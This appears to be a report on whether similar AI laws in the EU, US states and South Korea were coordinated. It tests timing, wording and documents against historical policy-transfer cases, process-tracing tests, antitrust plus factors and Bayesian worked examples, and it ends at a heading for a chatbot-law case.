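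Digital companies' spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than 33 per cent in two years, to €151 million a year, according to Corporate Europe Observatory figures cited in PISM's *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*. The total covers every digital law, so it can't show what companies requested on this one. To show that an outside drafter coordinated the laws, an investigator would need to find the same company asking for the same change in Brussels, Denver and Seoul.

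**US pressure** came through the threat of tariffs, but the evidence that it caused this delay is weaker. In *Europe's regulatory double bind*, Perugini cites Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, as linking tariff relief to changes in digital rules, but the report of this is dated 24 November 2025, five days after the Commission proposed the delay. In April 2026 another American official blamed "90 percent of issues" on the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for large platforms, rather than the AI Act. Earlier pressure may have mattered more, since Crum was reporting by August 2025 that signals from Washington and from European companies had led the Commission to consider a pause.

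American threats also failed to stop other measures. The Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act on 23 July 2026, four days before the AI delay took effect, and President Trump announced a trade investigation the next day. Brazil's lower house has since passed a bill that could put the largest American platforms under special antitrust rules (The Rio Times, *Brazil's Lower House Passes Big Tech Bill*, 2026), despite growing US trade pressure (Mann, *Brazil's Big Tech Bill Awaits House Vote*, 2026). Neither measure is an AI law, but both make it harder to assume that governments back down whenever Washington objects.

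Separate domestic causes are the best-documented explanation. One is the late European standards, and Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that member states as well as industry had raised concerns about the pace. The missing standards explain why the EU delayed better than they explain the length of the delay. The Commission had proposed tying the new start to a decision that the standards were ready. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the Parliament and the member states rejected that link and chose fixed dates. High-risk duties will therefore wait until December 2027 even if every standard is finished sooner. Legislators may have wanted certainty for companies, or more time.

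The amending law also tightened some rules. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* lists two new prohibitions, which a plain race to loosen rules would not produce, and new enforcement powers for the EU's AI Office. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating the law as a broad pause.

Perugini concludes that public sources can't establish how much external pressure contributed relative to the practical problems. That seems right for the EU, where both favored delay, but it matters less for judging whether governments acted together. Colorado's delay followed its own failed attempts to amend the act. South Korea's science ministry announced its suspension of fines about a week before the Commission's proposal, but after months of public discussion of a European pause, so influence could have run in either direction.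 The three governments also chose different remedies: new dates in the EU, a new statute in Colorado and a suspension of fines in South Korea. Separate causes, with competitive pressure as a secondary factor, explain that pattern better than a joint plan. Internal Commission papers from before November 2025 could show whether officials would still have sought a delay if the standards had arrived on time.

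## Cases of international policy transfer whose history is known

Explanations of older waves of similar laws are easier to check because treaties, blacklists and negotiating texts survive from them. Nobody outside the European Commission can yet check an explanation of its 2025 delay against the internal papers. For the older waves, an investigator can work out what the dates and wording alone would have suggested, then compare that with the record.

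The history of policy transfer is well documented for data protection, money laundering and trade agreements. It is less well documented for pandemic restrictions and age limits on social media, which spread at closer to the speed of AI laws.

### Data protection law

Sweden passed the first national data protection law in 1973. Greenleaf, in *172 countries with data privacy laws*, counts 172 countries with one by March 2025, an average of 3.3 new countries a year since 1973 and 5.4 a year since 2020. Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey's lower total, in *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*, includes only comprehensive laws already in effect.

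Four international texts account for much of the resemblance between these laws.

| Text | Date | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| OECD privacy guidelines | September 1980 | Not binding |
| Council of Europe Convention 108 | Opened for signature January 1981 | Binds the countries that ratify it, now more than 50 |
| EU data protection directive | October 1995 | Required member states to pass matching laws by October 1998 |
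| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Adopted April 2016, applied from May 2018 | Applies directly in every member state |

The texts name the earlier agreements they draw on. The directive's preamble states that its principles "give substance to and amplify" those of Convention 108. But Sweden, West Germany and France had all passed their own laws before the OECD published its guidelines, so the guidelines drew on national laws as well as inspiring later ones. Treating the guidelines as the source of every similar law would reverse the direction of influence for the earlier ones.

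Inside the EU, the similar laws were certainly the result of open coordination, because governments agreed on a directive that obliged them to pass such laws by a fixed date. Yet the laws' dates would have been weak evidence of coordination. In January 2000 the Commission decided to take five governments to court for missing the deadline, and France did not pass its main implementing law until August 2004, nearly six years late.

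Countries outside the EU had no such duty, but they had an incentive, because both the directive and the GDPR restrict transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection. CEPA, which maps the spread of GDPR-style laws, says countries chose the European model partly because they shared Europe's concerns and partly to keep data flowing. Japan is a well-documented example of the second reason. It wrote supplementary rules for data arriving from Europe, and the Commission attached them to its 2019 decision that Japan's protection was adequate.

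Albania is harder to classify. In December 2024, its parliament passed a law explicitly aligned with the GDPR, so the source is clear. The reason could be data flows or shared concerns, but Albania is also a candidate for EU membership, and candidates must bring their laws into line with the EU's.

Albania already had a data protection law from 2008, so its new one does not show up on an adoption curve that counts each country once. This omission is a growing problem. Greenleaf's *Global data privacy laws 2025* found that 12 countries passed their first such law in 2023 and 2024, and concluded that revisions of existing laws now matter more than first laws.

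An investigator could have learned very little from timing here. If countries passed their first laws at random times, at the recent rate of 5.4 a year, about 61 per cent of years would contain at least one month in which two or more countries did so. Wording would have been more useful, since European terms and concepts recur in laws on several continents. The investigator could have traced them to Brussels and Strasbourg, but could not have told from the wording whether a given country adopted them under a treaty duty, for market access or out of admiration.

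### Anti-money-laundering rules

The G7 governments created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989. A year later it issued forty recommendations, which ask governments to make money laundering a crime and to require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. The recommendations are not legally binding, but more than 170 countries adopted rules based on them in under twenty years.

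Blacklists explain some of this. In 2000 and 2001 the FATF reviewed 47 countries and territories and listed 23 of them as "non-cooperative". It told its members to have their banks give special attention to business involving those places, which made that business slower and more expensive. In June 2001 it threatened countermeasures against Russia, Nauru and the Philippines unless they passed significant legislation by 30 September.

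Russia enacted a law on 7 August, Nauru on 28 August and the Philippines on 29 September.

The FATF made its threat in June, before the attacks of 11 September, so the attacks can't explain the deadline. They may have made the vote easier in the Philippines, which legislated 18 days later, when terrorist financing was suddenly a concern everywhere. Someone with only the dates of the laws would see three countries with little in common legislating within eight weeks of each other, and could reasonably attribute at least the Philippine law to a common shock.

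The FATF then judged the Philippines' 2001 law too weak and set a new deadline of 15 March 2003. The Philippines amended the law on 7 March. Two laws passed just before deadlines are much harder to attribute to luck than one. The case also meets the conditions that Simmons and colleagues set for an allegation of coercion, because the actor, the policy it wanted and the channel of pressure are all on record.

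The listing of 23 places can't explain why there were 170 adopters. The political scientist Jason Sharman studied the other adopters in *Power and Discourse in Policy Diffusion* (2008), using interviews with officials and observation of their meetings. Sharman argued that developing countries adopted the rules through a mixture of coercion, emulation and competition. Having the standard package had become expected of a respectable state, and a financial centre without it risked losing foreign banks, whether or not the package reduced crime.

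Other scholars prefer to explain the spread of anti-money-laundering rules as governments learning from each other, but there was little evidence of success for them to learn from. Their case would be stronger if officials' files contained estimates of how much laundering the rules had prevented in other countries.

Emulation and coercion remain hard to separate for countries that the FATF never listed, because some of them may have legislated for fear of being listed next. Comparing their laws would not help, since governments that copied willingly and those that acted out of fear would both have started from the FATF's forty recommendations.

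### Trade agreements

In *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied-and-Pasted?*, Allee and Elsig (2015) compared each of 211 two-party trade agreements signed between 1954 and 2009 with earlier agreements and others signed in the same year. They counted any run of five or more identical words as a match.

The median agreement took 69 per cent of its text from its single closest match, and the most common result was 85 to 89 per cent. These results do not depend much on the five-word rule, since average overlap fell by about ten percentage points when Allee and Elsig counted only whole matching sentences. The agreements that borrowed little mostly shared less than 20 per cent of their text with any other, so negotiators tended either to start from an old treaty or to write most of a new one.

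Negotiators nearly always started from one of their own side's treaties. In the pairs of agreements with the greatest overlap, the two agreements almost always had a party in common. Albania's agreements with Bosnia and with Moldova, both from 2003, were 99 per cent alike. The European Free Trade Association (EFTA), a bloc of countries outside the EU, signed agreements with Estonia and Latvia in 1995 that were 97 per cent alike.

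Estonia and Latvia accepted obligations with matching dates and wording. Their shared partner, EFTA, is enough to explain the matching text, though the two governments may also have talked. An investigator who looked only at the two countries' obligations might naturally infer that these Baltic neighbours had worked out a joint position. EFTA's role resembles that of a lobbyist who brings one draft to two legislatures, except that EFTA is named in both documents.

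Matching text can also have opposite explanations, and the percentage that matches can't show which one applies. Marginal Revolution's *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied and Pasted?* (2019) quotes the abstract of the study's published version, which found that at least 100 agreements took 80 per cent or more of their contents from one earlier treaty. Such copying was most common among governments with little capacity to draft their own text and among powerful states that wanted to spread their preferred rules.

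The most convincing evidence in the 2015 paper is a drafting error in the 2008 agreement between Canada and Peru, whose annexes contain a "Schedule of Colombia". Canada was negotiating with Colombia at around the same time, and somebody evidently pasted from the wrong file. Allee and Elsig had sensible reasons for removing most annexes before they ran their software, but their overlap score would probably have missed this error as a result.

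The second and third closest matches were often nearly as close as the first, so it is difficult to prove which member of a family a treaty came from, even though it is easy to prove that the treaty belongs to that family.

Todd Allee and Andrew Lugg examined whose rules had prevailed in the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), an agreement negotiated by 12 countries, by comparing it with 74 earlier agreements that its members had signed. *Who Wrote the TPP?* (2016), which quotes their article at length, reports that the ten agreements closest to the TPP were all American. 80 per cent of the language in past American investment chapters reappeared in the TPP's investment chapter.

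The 80 per cent figure is the share of the old American chapters' wording that survived in the new text. A new chapter could contain all of an old one and still consist mostly of new text, so the figure doesn't show how much of the final chapter was American. The pattern across all 74 agreements is still strong evidence that American negotiators supplied much of the text.

Wording from US trade agreements continued to spread after the United States withdrew from the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP) in January 2017. *Power by Proxy* (Frank, 2023) examines the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, which 15 countries in Asia and the Pacific signed in November 2020. Although the United States took no part in those negotiations, language from its agreements made up a disproportionate share of the final text, while earlier Chinese, Japanese and Indian language was largely absent. Frank's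 explanation is that countries from the TPP talks brought the wording with them.

The text comparison correctly showed where the language began, but it would have been a very poor guide to who took part.

### COVID-19 restrictions in spring 2020

All governments faced the same virus in March 2020, which explains why they reacted. In *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues (2020) asked why they reacted at almost the same time. Four of five common types of restriction, including school closures and bans on public events, reached about 80 per cent of OECD countries within two weeks, even though those countries differed a good deal in how far the virus had spread and how well their hospitals could cope.

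Sebhatu and colleagues followed 36 countries day by day from 15 January to 30 March. Their event-history model included each country's death rate, hospital beds, age structure and population density, and the number of countries in its region that had already adopted the measure. Each additional adopter in the region raised the rate of adoption by 32 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 13 to 54), so three more would more than double it (1.32³ ≈ 2.3). A country's own death rate predicted adoption poorly. Stronger democracies acted more slowly but responded more to what nearby countries had done.

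Sebhatu and colleagues counted adopters by region because a common shock alone could make the total number of adopters predict further adoption. But the virus also spread regionally, so neighbouring governments became alarmed at similar times, and deaths lag infections by weeks, which makes them a late measure of what ministers feared. The model also measures time from each country's first case, so it does not directly control for the calendar date, and the number of adopters can only rise as March goes on. The main results held when the researchers added a term for the World Health Organization's declaration of a pandemic on 11 March, but they left it out of the main model because it was too closely correlated with the adoption counts.

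*The value conflict between freedom and security* notes that national pandemic plans already provided for some measures, such as closing schools, but not for others, such as closing borders. Simultaneous school closures are therefore weak evidence that governments were copying each other, since many may have been following their own existing plans, and border closures would be a better test.

*Decision-Making in the Dark* (2025), by Luigi Curini, Gianmarco Daniele and Piero Stanig, uses daily data on OECD countries up to March 2022. It finds that governments imitated one another when tightening COVID restrictions but not when reopening (summarized in *Countries Imitated COVID Tightening—But Not Reopenings*). If unmeasured regional waves of infection were creating a false appearance of imitation, it should also appear when governments relaxed their rules. The asymmetry therefore favours real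 influence, although it might also arise because alarm comes more suddenly than relief.

In spring 2020, about four-fifths of a group of rich countries adopted the same COVID-19 measures within two weeks. They could have done so without a joint plan. Most likely, the virus pushed nearly every country to act that spring, and watching their neighbours led them to act at closer to the same time.

### Age limits for social media

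Australia's parliament voted in November 2024 to ban under-16s from holding social media accounts, and the ban took effect on 10 December 2025. *The World's Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals* (Perrino, 2026) reports that more than 60 countries were formally exploring restrictions by mid-October 2026. Eleven had passed or implemented them: Australia, Brazil, China, Egypt, Gabon, Indonesia, Malaysia, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and Vietnam. Only seven countries had a ban in operation.

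A July news agency tally in Hürriyet Daily News' *Growing list of countries move to ban social media for children* listed just over 20 countries, five of them with restrictions in force. This tally and the later count use different definitions, so the difference between them doesn't show that 40 governments joined in three months.

Some countries on Perrino's list were not following Australia. China was limiting children's time online years before Australia acted. Brazil's bill had been before its Senate since 2022, and the resulting law links under-16s' accounts to their parents' accounts rather than imposing a ban.

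Britain and the United Arab Emirates look more like followers. On 15 June, ABC News' *The UK is banning children's social media use* (2026) reported Britain's plan for an under-16 ban. Three days later, Tusing's *UAE bans social media for under-15s* (2026) reported the Emirati restriction. Such a short gap could easily arise by chance. If eight governments made such announcements on random dates between Australia's start date and mid-October, at least two would announce within three days of each other about 43 per cent of the time.

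Start dates would also have misled an investigator. Malaysia's ban was due to start in June 2026, which would have made that month look even busier, but the government postponed it to January 2027 after social media companies declined to comply with its identity checks.

Officials elsewhere have named Australia in public statements. Malaysia's communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, said in November 2025 that the government was studying how Australia and other countries enforced their limits. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told the European Parliament in September 2025 that she was watching the Australian policy closely. These remarks show that officials were paying attention to Australia, which is the minimum that diffusion requires.

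The psychologist Jonathan Haidt also proposed an under-16 ban in *The Anxious Generation*, a 2024 best-seller. A government that chose 16 could therefore have taken it from the Australian law, from the book, or from a minister who had read the book because of the law. The Emirates' choice of 15 is a little more informative because it is evidence against a single agreed text, as is Perrino's finding that the bans in operation differ in minimum age, the services they cover and how they verify age.

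In the first few months of Australia's ban, more than 80 per cent of under-16s there kept using social media accounts. If other governments were learning from these results, they should have hesitated or changed the design. Estonia, Mexico and South Africa have ruled out or opposed a full ban, and the EU and Canada have proposed laws that put more weight on safe design, but they may also have objected on principle. Britain and the Emirates announced their plans after barely six months of Australian experience. Emulation, or pressure from worried parents at home, fits that haste better than learning does.

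### Scoring the tests

In the table, "right" means that a test used alone would have pointed to the best-supported cause. "Partial" means it would have shown a connection or ruled something out without identifying the cause. "Wrong" means it would have pointed to a different cause.

| Case | Best-supported cause | Timing | Order of adoption | Wording | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection: 172 countries, 1973–2025 | Open coordination in the EU; market access and emulation outside it | Wrong: adoptions trickled in over decades | Partial: Europe mostly went first | Partial: European source, reason unknown | Right: directive, adequacy decisions |
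| Money laundering: over 170 countries from 1990 | Coercion of listed countries; emulation and competition elsewhere | Wrong: a 2001 law looks like a response to terrorism | Right for threatened countries, which acted just before deadlines | Partial: FATF source, reason unknown | Right: blacklists and published threats |
| Trade: 211 agreements, 1954–2009 | Governments reusing their own treaties | Partial: close dates often meant a shared partner | Partial: too many possible ancestors | Right: overlap and a pasted error | Right: the signatories are named |
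| COVID-19: about 80% of OECD countries in two weeks | Common shock, probably sped up by diffusion | Partial: finds the shock, misses the influence | Partial: outbreaks were regional too | Not tested | Partial: pandemic plans explain school closures |
| Social media: 11 countries by October 2026 | Probably diffusion from Australia, with a shared worry | Partial: interest grew after Australia acted | Partial: some "followers" had started earlier | Partial: differences count against one agreed text | Partial: some leaders cited Australia |

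Timing was the worst indicator of coordination, because speed seems to reflect urgency far more than planning. If we ranked the five cases by speed, the pandemic restrictions would look the most tightly organised, and the EU directive would look loosely organised even though it was a binding plan with a deadline.

A text's wording was good evidence of where it came from but poor evidence of why a government had used it. Trade was the exception, because the treaties name their parties. Order of adoption was most useful for money laundering, where the FATF had announced in advance which governments it was threatening. An investigator could then check whether the timing of those governments' actions matched the threats, which is a much more precise test than asking who acted first.

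The table's high marks for documents may be inflated, because it includes only cases that somebody left a record of. A plan that stayed secret can't appear in any such sample, and may be classified in the literature as diffusion or common shock. The table can therefore show how often a test falsely indicates coordination, but not how often it would miss a hidden plan. Leaked plans, like Workday's confidential draft, fill a little of this gap, but they probably overrepresent schemes with many participants, any of whom could have leaked them.

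## Finding documents and weighing the evidence together

Comparing texts can show that two laws are related, but showing who sent what to whom usually takes documents. The most useful ones date from before the bills became public, because after that anyone could have copied the wording. Few cases have a complete set, so an investigator needs a way to combine partial records with evidence from timing and text.

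### Records that show contact or agreement

| Record | What it can prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Draft files | A drafter had a clause by a certain date | Many legislatures keep drafts confidential |
| Document metadata (names and dates stored inside a file) | Whose software created or saved the file | People reuse old files, so the stored author may be someone else |
| Emails | Who sent a text, to whom and when | Searches can miss personal accounts and messaging apps |
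| Lobbying registers | An organisation paid someone to lobby, sometimes on a named bill | They rarely include draft text |
| Hearing testimony | Who backed a bill, and how its sponsor explained its origin | Witnesses choose what to mention in public |
| Meeting logs | Two people met on a certain date | The stated topic is often vague |
| Communiqués | What governments jointly promised in public | The promises are often too general to explain a clause |
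| Memoranda of understanding | Tasks that governments agreed to share, sometimes with deadlines | Many cover only research or exchanges of information |

Most of these records prove contact, which is far more common than agreement. A calendar can show that two sponsors met in January, but only an email, a memorandum or a draft can show that they agreed on a clause.

Emails can identify a drafter whose text was never public, which comparing public documents cannot do. In 2014 The New York Times used emails from open-records requests to show that Oklahoma's attorney general, Scott Pruitt, had sent federal regulators a letter that lawyers for an energy company, Devon, had written almost in full. Metadata is more ambiguous. In 2004 California's attorney general, Bill Lockyer, circulated a draft letter about file-sharing software to other states' attorneys general, and the file's metadata included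 the name of a film industry lobbyist, who might have written the letter or only reviewed it.

Access to records depends on where the lawmakers work. In the United States, the federal Freedom of Information Act covers agencies but not Congress, and state laws vary. Massachusetts exempts its legislature. California lets legislators withhold preliminary drafts and their own correspondence, while Washington's supreme court ruled in 2019 that individual legislators must comply with the state's public records law. When a legislator's emails are exempt, an investigator can often request copies from a state agency or public university that received them.

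The EU gives its citizens and residents a right to documents from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission, with exceptions, including for unfinished decisions. Commissioners and members of the Parliament also publish many of their meetings with lobbyists. In 2018 the EU's General Court ruled that the Parliament could not automatically withhold the tables in which negotiators compare their positions clause by clause. These tables are especially useful for tracing wording because they show which institution proposed each phrase.

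In less open systems, an investigator may have only published drafts, official media and the records of foreign counterparts. China's rules on access to government information, for example, do not cover the Communist Party bodies that decide much of its policy. If a Chinese ministry exchanged drafts with a European one, the European copy is the one to request. Any collection of documents will therefore overrepresent contacts between open governments, so more records of contact for Oregon than for Vietnam are only weak evidence that Oregon had more contact.

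### Four tests for a piece of evidence

Political scientists use process tracing to reconstruct how a particular decision came about, checking each explanation against evidence from inside the case. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sets out four tests, which differ in how much passing strengthens an explanation and how much failing weakens it.

| Test | If the explanation passes | If it fails |
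|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Slightly stronger | Slightly weaker |
| Hoop | Still possible, but not confirmed | Eliminated |
| Smoking gun | Confirmed | Somewhat weaker |
| Doubly decisive | Confirmed, and its rivals eliminated | Eliminated |

The sponsor of Washington's 2024 bill on automated decisions had spoken to a California legislator. This is a **straw in the wind** for the claim that the two states coordinated their bills. Legislators often talk to colleagues in other states, so the conversation supports the claim only slightly, and its absence would have weakened the claim only slightly.

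A **hoop** test checks for something that must be true if the explanation is right. If Montana copied its right-to-compute law from ALEC's model act, some version of the model must have existed before the law. The law came about four months before ALEC adopted the model, so the claim fails unless an early draft was circulating. Any bill from 2026 would pass this test, so passing is only weak evidence that a bill was copied from the model.

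The wrong federal citation in Missouri's vetoed bill was a **smoking gun** for the claim that its text came from an ALEC model. If the citation had been right, ALEC could still have been the source, because a careful copyist would have corrected the error.

**Doubly decisive** evidence is rare, but EU law sometimes produces it by design. The 1995 data protection directive required every national law implementing it to cite it, either in the text or on official publication. A citation therefore identifies a law as part of the joint plan, and its absence means the law was not a proper implementing measure. However, a citation can't show that a government would have done nothing without the directive.

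Collier warns against applying the categories rigidly, since the same fact can be one kind of test for one hypothesis and another kind for a different one. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, would drop the categories, because evidence supports an explanation to some degree rather than showing that it passes or fails. They cite a published example of a "smoking gun" that had a 20 per cent chance of turning up if the hypothesis was true and a 5 per cent chance if it was false. Such evidence is four times as likely if the hypothesis is true, which is useful but well short of confirmation.

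### What competition law can add

Courts face a similar problem when rival companies charge the same price. The companies may have formed a cartel, or each may be watching the others' prices and matching them. American courts don't accept parallel pricing alone as proof of an agreement. They look for "plus factors". *Plus Factors and Agreement in Antitrust Law* (Kovacic, Marshall and colleagues, 2011) defines these as conduct and outcomes that are largely inconsistent with companies acting alone but consistent with explicit coordination.

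The usual factors include actions that would hurt a company unless its rivals did the same, regular opportunities to communicate, unusually high profits and contrived excuses for suspicious conduct. Kovacic and colleagues complain that courts rarely rank these factors, and propose measuring each one's strength by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing it in a cartel divided by the probability of seeing it among competing companies.

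Their two examples, with illustrative figures, show how much the factors can differ. In the first, a company tells its sales staff to put price before volume. If 15 per cent of cartels do this but only 0.1 per cent of competing companies do, the evidence has a strength of 150 and raises a 25 per cent suspicion of a cartel to 98 per cent. In the second, stable market shares might occur in two-thirds of cartels and a fifth of competitive markets, which gives a strength of 3.3 and raises the same suspicion only to 53 per cent.

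The strength of the evidence also depends on the industry. The machines that make linerboard, the flat outer layer of cardboard boxes, run at one speed day and night, so producers' shares of output barely change even without a cartel. Stable shares would be more suspicious in the vitamin industry, where output varies more. Similarly, if two legislatures pass similar AI laws at nearly the same time, the timing is weak evidence of coordination if both sessions were about to end.

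Several modest factors can together make a strong case. Starting from even odds, two independent factors of strength 4 are enough to raise the probability of coordination above 90 per cent. But Leslie (2021), in *The Probative Synergy of Plus Factors in Price-Fixing Litigation*, finds that American courts increasingly consider each piece of evidence on its own, judge it insufficient and give it no weight. An investigator of AI laws could easily make the same mistake by dismissing the dates, then the clause, then the emails, without asking how often all three would occur together. The opposite mistake is to forget the starting odds. If the probability of coordination starts at 10 per cent, it takes evidence with a combined strength of 81 to raise it to 90 per cent.

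The comparison between companies and legislatures fails in several ways. A company that raises its price alone may lose customers, so a costly parallel rise can suggest an agreement. A state that acts alone in regulating chatbots usually risks much less, so it has less need for a pact. A clearer sign of coordination would be a law that takes effect only if other states pass the same one. Oregon passed such a law in 2019, making its move to permanent daylight saving time depend on California and Washington doing the same.

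Opportunities to communicate are also nearly worthless as evidence here, because legislators from every state meet at the same conferences. Copying is normal in lawmaking, so matching laws have more innocent explanations than matching prices do. Legislators can usually coordinate lawfully and in public, so they have less reason to hide a plan than executives, who can go to prison for fixing prices. But an investigator lacks a litigant's power to demand internal files.

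### A worked calculation

All the figures in this example are invented. Two states have passed similar AI laws, and an investigator wants to compare independent response, diffusion and coordination. The calculation has three steps:

1. Give each explanation a prior, meaning its probability before the new evidence. The priors must add up to 1.
2. For each piece of evidence, estimate how likely it would be if each explanation were true, and multiply the prior by these likelihoods.
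3. Divide each product by the sum of all three.

| | Independent response | Diffusion | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Close timing | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Shared unusual clause | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Product | 0.0015 | 0.036 | 0.024 |
| **Probability so far** | **2%** | **59%** | **39%** |
| Clause in use before any public version existed | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| New product | 0.00075 | 0.0036 | 0.0168 |
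| **Final probability** | **4%** | **17%** | **79%** |

The timing hardly matters, because busy legislatures often act within days of each other by coincidence. The clause nearly rules out the possibility that the states acted independently, since it is 30 times more likely if one copied the other than if each acted independently. But it is only twice as likely under coordination as under copying, so copying remains the best explanation.

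The investigator then finds a dated draft showing that the second state's staff were using the clause before anyone had published it. This rules out copying from a public text, and the 0.1 covers the chance that someone passed along a private copy without any joint plan. Two independent drafters could easily both have written the clause by then, so the probability of independent response rises slightly, from 2 to 4 per cent.

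The result depends heavily on the priors:

| Priors: independent, diffusion, coordination | After timing and clause | After the draft as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 2%, 59%, 39% | 4%, 17%, 79% |
| 0.55, 0.44, 0.01 | 4%, 91%, 5% | 13%, 61%, 26% |
| One-third each | 1%, 27%, 72% | 1%, 5%, 94% |

Someone who thinks coordination happens in one case out of a hundred should still prefer diffusion after seeing the draft, while someone who began with equal priors should be fairly sure of coordination. The draft makes coordination more probable in all three rows, so the two readers can see that they disagree about the starting point and not about the draft. Fairfield and Charman therefore recommend showing results from several priors. They also suggest reserving the word "decisive" for evidence about 1,000 times likelier under one explanation than under the other. The three pieces of evidence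 here together favour coordination over diffusion by a factor of about 19, well below that threshold.

**Counting linked evidence twice** can badly distort the calculation. Suppose the investigator has only the timing and the matching clause as evidence, then notices that the adjacent definition also matches. Multiplying by the clause's likelihoods again would raise the probability of coordination from 39 to 57 per cent. But anyone who copied the clause would probably have copied the definition too, whether or not there was a plan. Given the first match, the second might be 90 per cent likely under both diffusion and coordination, so it should not change their relative probabilities.

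Sources can also depend on one another. Fairfield and Charman describe an informant who tells a researcher a story that a newspaper had printed seven months earlier. The informant may have read it there, so the interview adds less evidence than it seems to. They also advise treating "the sponsor told us X" as the evidence, rather than X itself. If a sponsor would deny using a lobbyist's draft whether or not they had used one, the denial has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

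The right explanation may also not be among the three. Perhaps both drafters asked the same chatbot or adviser without anyone directing them to it. Suppose this undirected common source gets a prior of 0.1, subtracted from the prior for independent response, and likelihoods of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.3. The probability of coordination then falls from 79 to 64 per cent, and the common source gets 20 per cent. Investigators should start again from the priors whenever they think of a new explanation.

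The explanations compared in a calculation like this must also be mutually exclusive. Real laws often have mixed histories, so it is safer to run the calculation on one clause at a time. The numbers will always be partly arbitrary, as Fairfield and Charman admit. Assigning them is useful mainly because people must then state which piece of evidence the conclusion depends on.

### When no documents turn up

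A search that finds no documents can be strong evidence against coordination or almost no evidence at all. Gonzalez-Ocantos and LaPorte (2021), in *Process Tracing and the Problem of Missing Data*, advise asking how the people involved would have decided whether to leave traces. If the theory of coordination gives them reasons to avoid writing things down, missing records don't count much against it.

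The chance of finding a record of a real plan is roughly the chance that someone wrote it down, times the chance that it survived, times the chance that a search would produce it. In two more invented cases, take the 39 per cent for coordination from before the draft appeared:

- **A thorough search in an open state.** Each chance is 90 per cent, so a search would find a real plan 73 per cent of the time. Finding nothing cuts coordination from 39 to 15 per cent.
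- **A request to a closed government.** The plan was 90 per cent likely to be in writing, but only half of such records survive and a request produces one in ten of those. A search would succeed less than 5 per cent of the time, and finding nothing cuts coordination only to 38 per cent.

The wording of a refusal also matters. An agency that withholds twelve emails has confirmed that they exist, though not what they contain. A reply that no records were found does not prove that none exist, because the agency may have searched only official accounts. In May 2025 the EU's General Court ruled against the Commission over text messages between its president, Ursula von der Leyen, and the chief executive of Pfizer, because the Commission had not plausibly explained why it could not find them.

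People who doubt a secret plan often argue that someone would have talked. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to put numbers on this. If *N* people know a secret and each has a yearly chance *p* of exposing it, the chance that it comes out within *t* years is

1 − exp(−*t*[1 − (1 − *p*)*ᴺ*])

Grimes estimated *p* from three exposed secrets: the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance of internet users, the Tuskegee study that left Black men with syphilis untreated, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. The lowest estimate was about four in a million per person per year and the highest was about 60 times that. Using the lowest estimate, Grimes calculated that up to 1,257 people could keep a secret for ten years with no more than a 5 per cent risk of exposure.

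That counts against theories that need hundreds of thousands of scientists to stay silent, but a plan to place one clause in two bills might involve 20 people. By Grimes's formula, the chance that such a plan would be exposed within five years is about 0.04 per cent with the lowest estimate and 2.4 per cent with the highest. If nobody in such a small group has revealed a plan, that is therefore almost no evidence that there wasn't one.

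Hagen's *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022) rejects even the broader argument. Grimes used only exposed secrets, and nobody knows how many others were kept, so *p* is probably too high. But Grimes also deliberately favoured the conspirators by counting whole institutions as in on the secret, including all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency, which makes *p* too low. Nobody can tell how far the two errors cancel out. In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), one critic called the model's inputs "completely unsupportable". Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed equations that were wrong for groups whose size changes, but the results for groups of constant size stand.

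Hagen's most useful objection for lawmaking is that a leak doesn't always expose a secret. Several people had revealed parts of the surveillance programme before Edward Snowden, but he brought proof. A legislative aide's anonymous remark that "the industry wrote this" may likewise expose little without the draft. Secrecy also needs to last only until the vote, so a plan can succeed even if it is exposed a year later.

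However, Grimes modelled only leaks from insiders. Legislative plans usually involve sending someone a text, which leaves copies for outsiders to find, and Workday's confidential draft became public while the bills were still new. When judging whether a small group coordinated, it is more useful to consider how many places an investigator has searched than how many people have kept quiet.

### A scale of verdicts

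People often call two laws "coordinated" when they mean only that the laws are alike. A scale with a different word for each claim makes that harder to do.

| Verdict | What it claims | Minimum evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | The laws do comparable things | A careful reading of both | The risk levels in Vietnam's and the EU's AI laws |
| Related | The texts are connected, by an unknown route | Shared errors or several arbitrary details | Rhode Island's 2024 bill and Workday's draft |
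| Copied | One drafter worked from the other text | Proof that the drafter could have seen it, and features that show the direction | Wyoming's school guidance, from TeachAI's template |
| Same source | Both drafters used a third text | Each text is closer to the third than to the other | West Virginia's and Utah's school guidance |
| Placed | One organisation put the same provision in several places | Records that it supplied the text or recruited the sponsors | Workday's ideas in California and Connecticut |
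| Agreed | Governments or sponsors committed themselves to the same provision | A record of the commitment from before the votes | EU countries' laws under the 1995 directive |

"Copied" and "same source" are alternative findings, and establishing one does not help prove the other. Both are compatible with diffusion. Only "placed" and "agreed" are findings of coordination, whether open or secret.

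The investigator should also state how confident they are in each verdict. For the "controlling factor" clause in the 2024 California and Connecticut bills, the verdict would be "probably placed" but not "agreed", because no known record shows the two sponsors settling on it together.

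## Worked case: US state chatbot laws of 2025 and 2026

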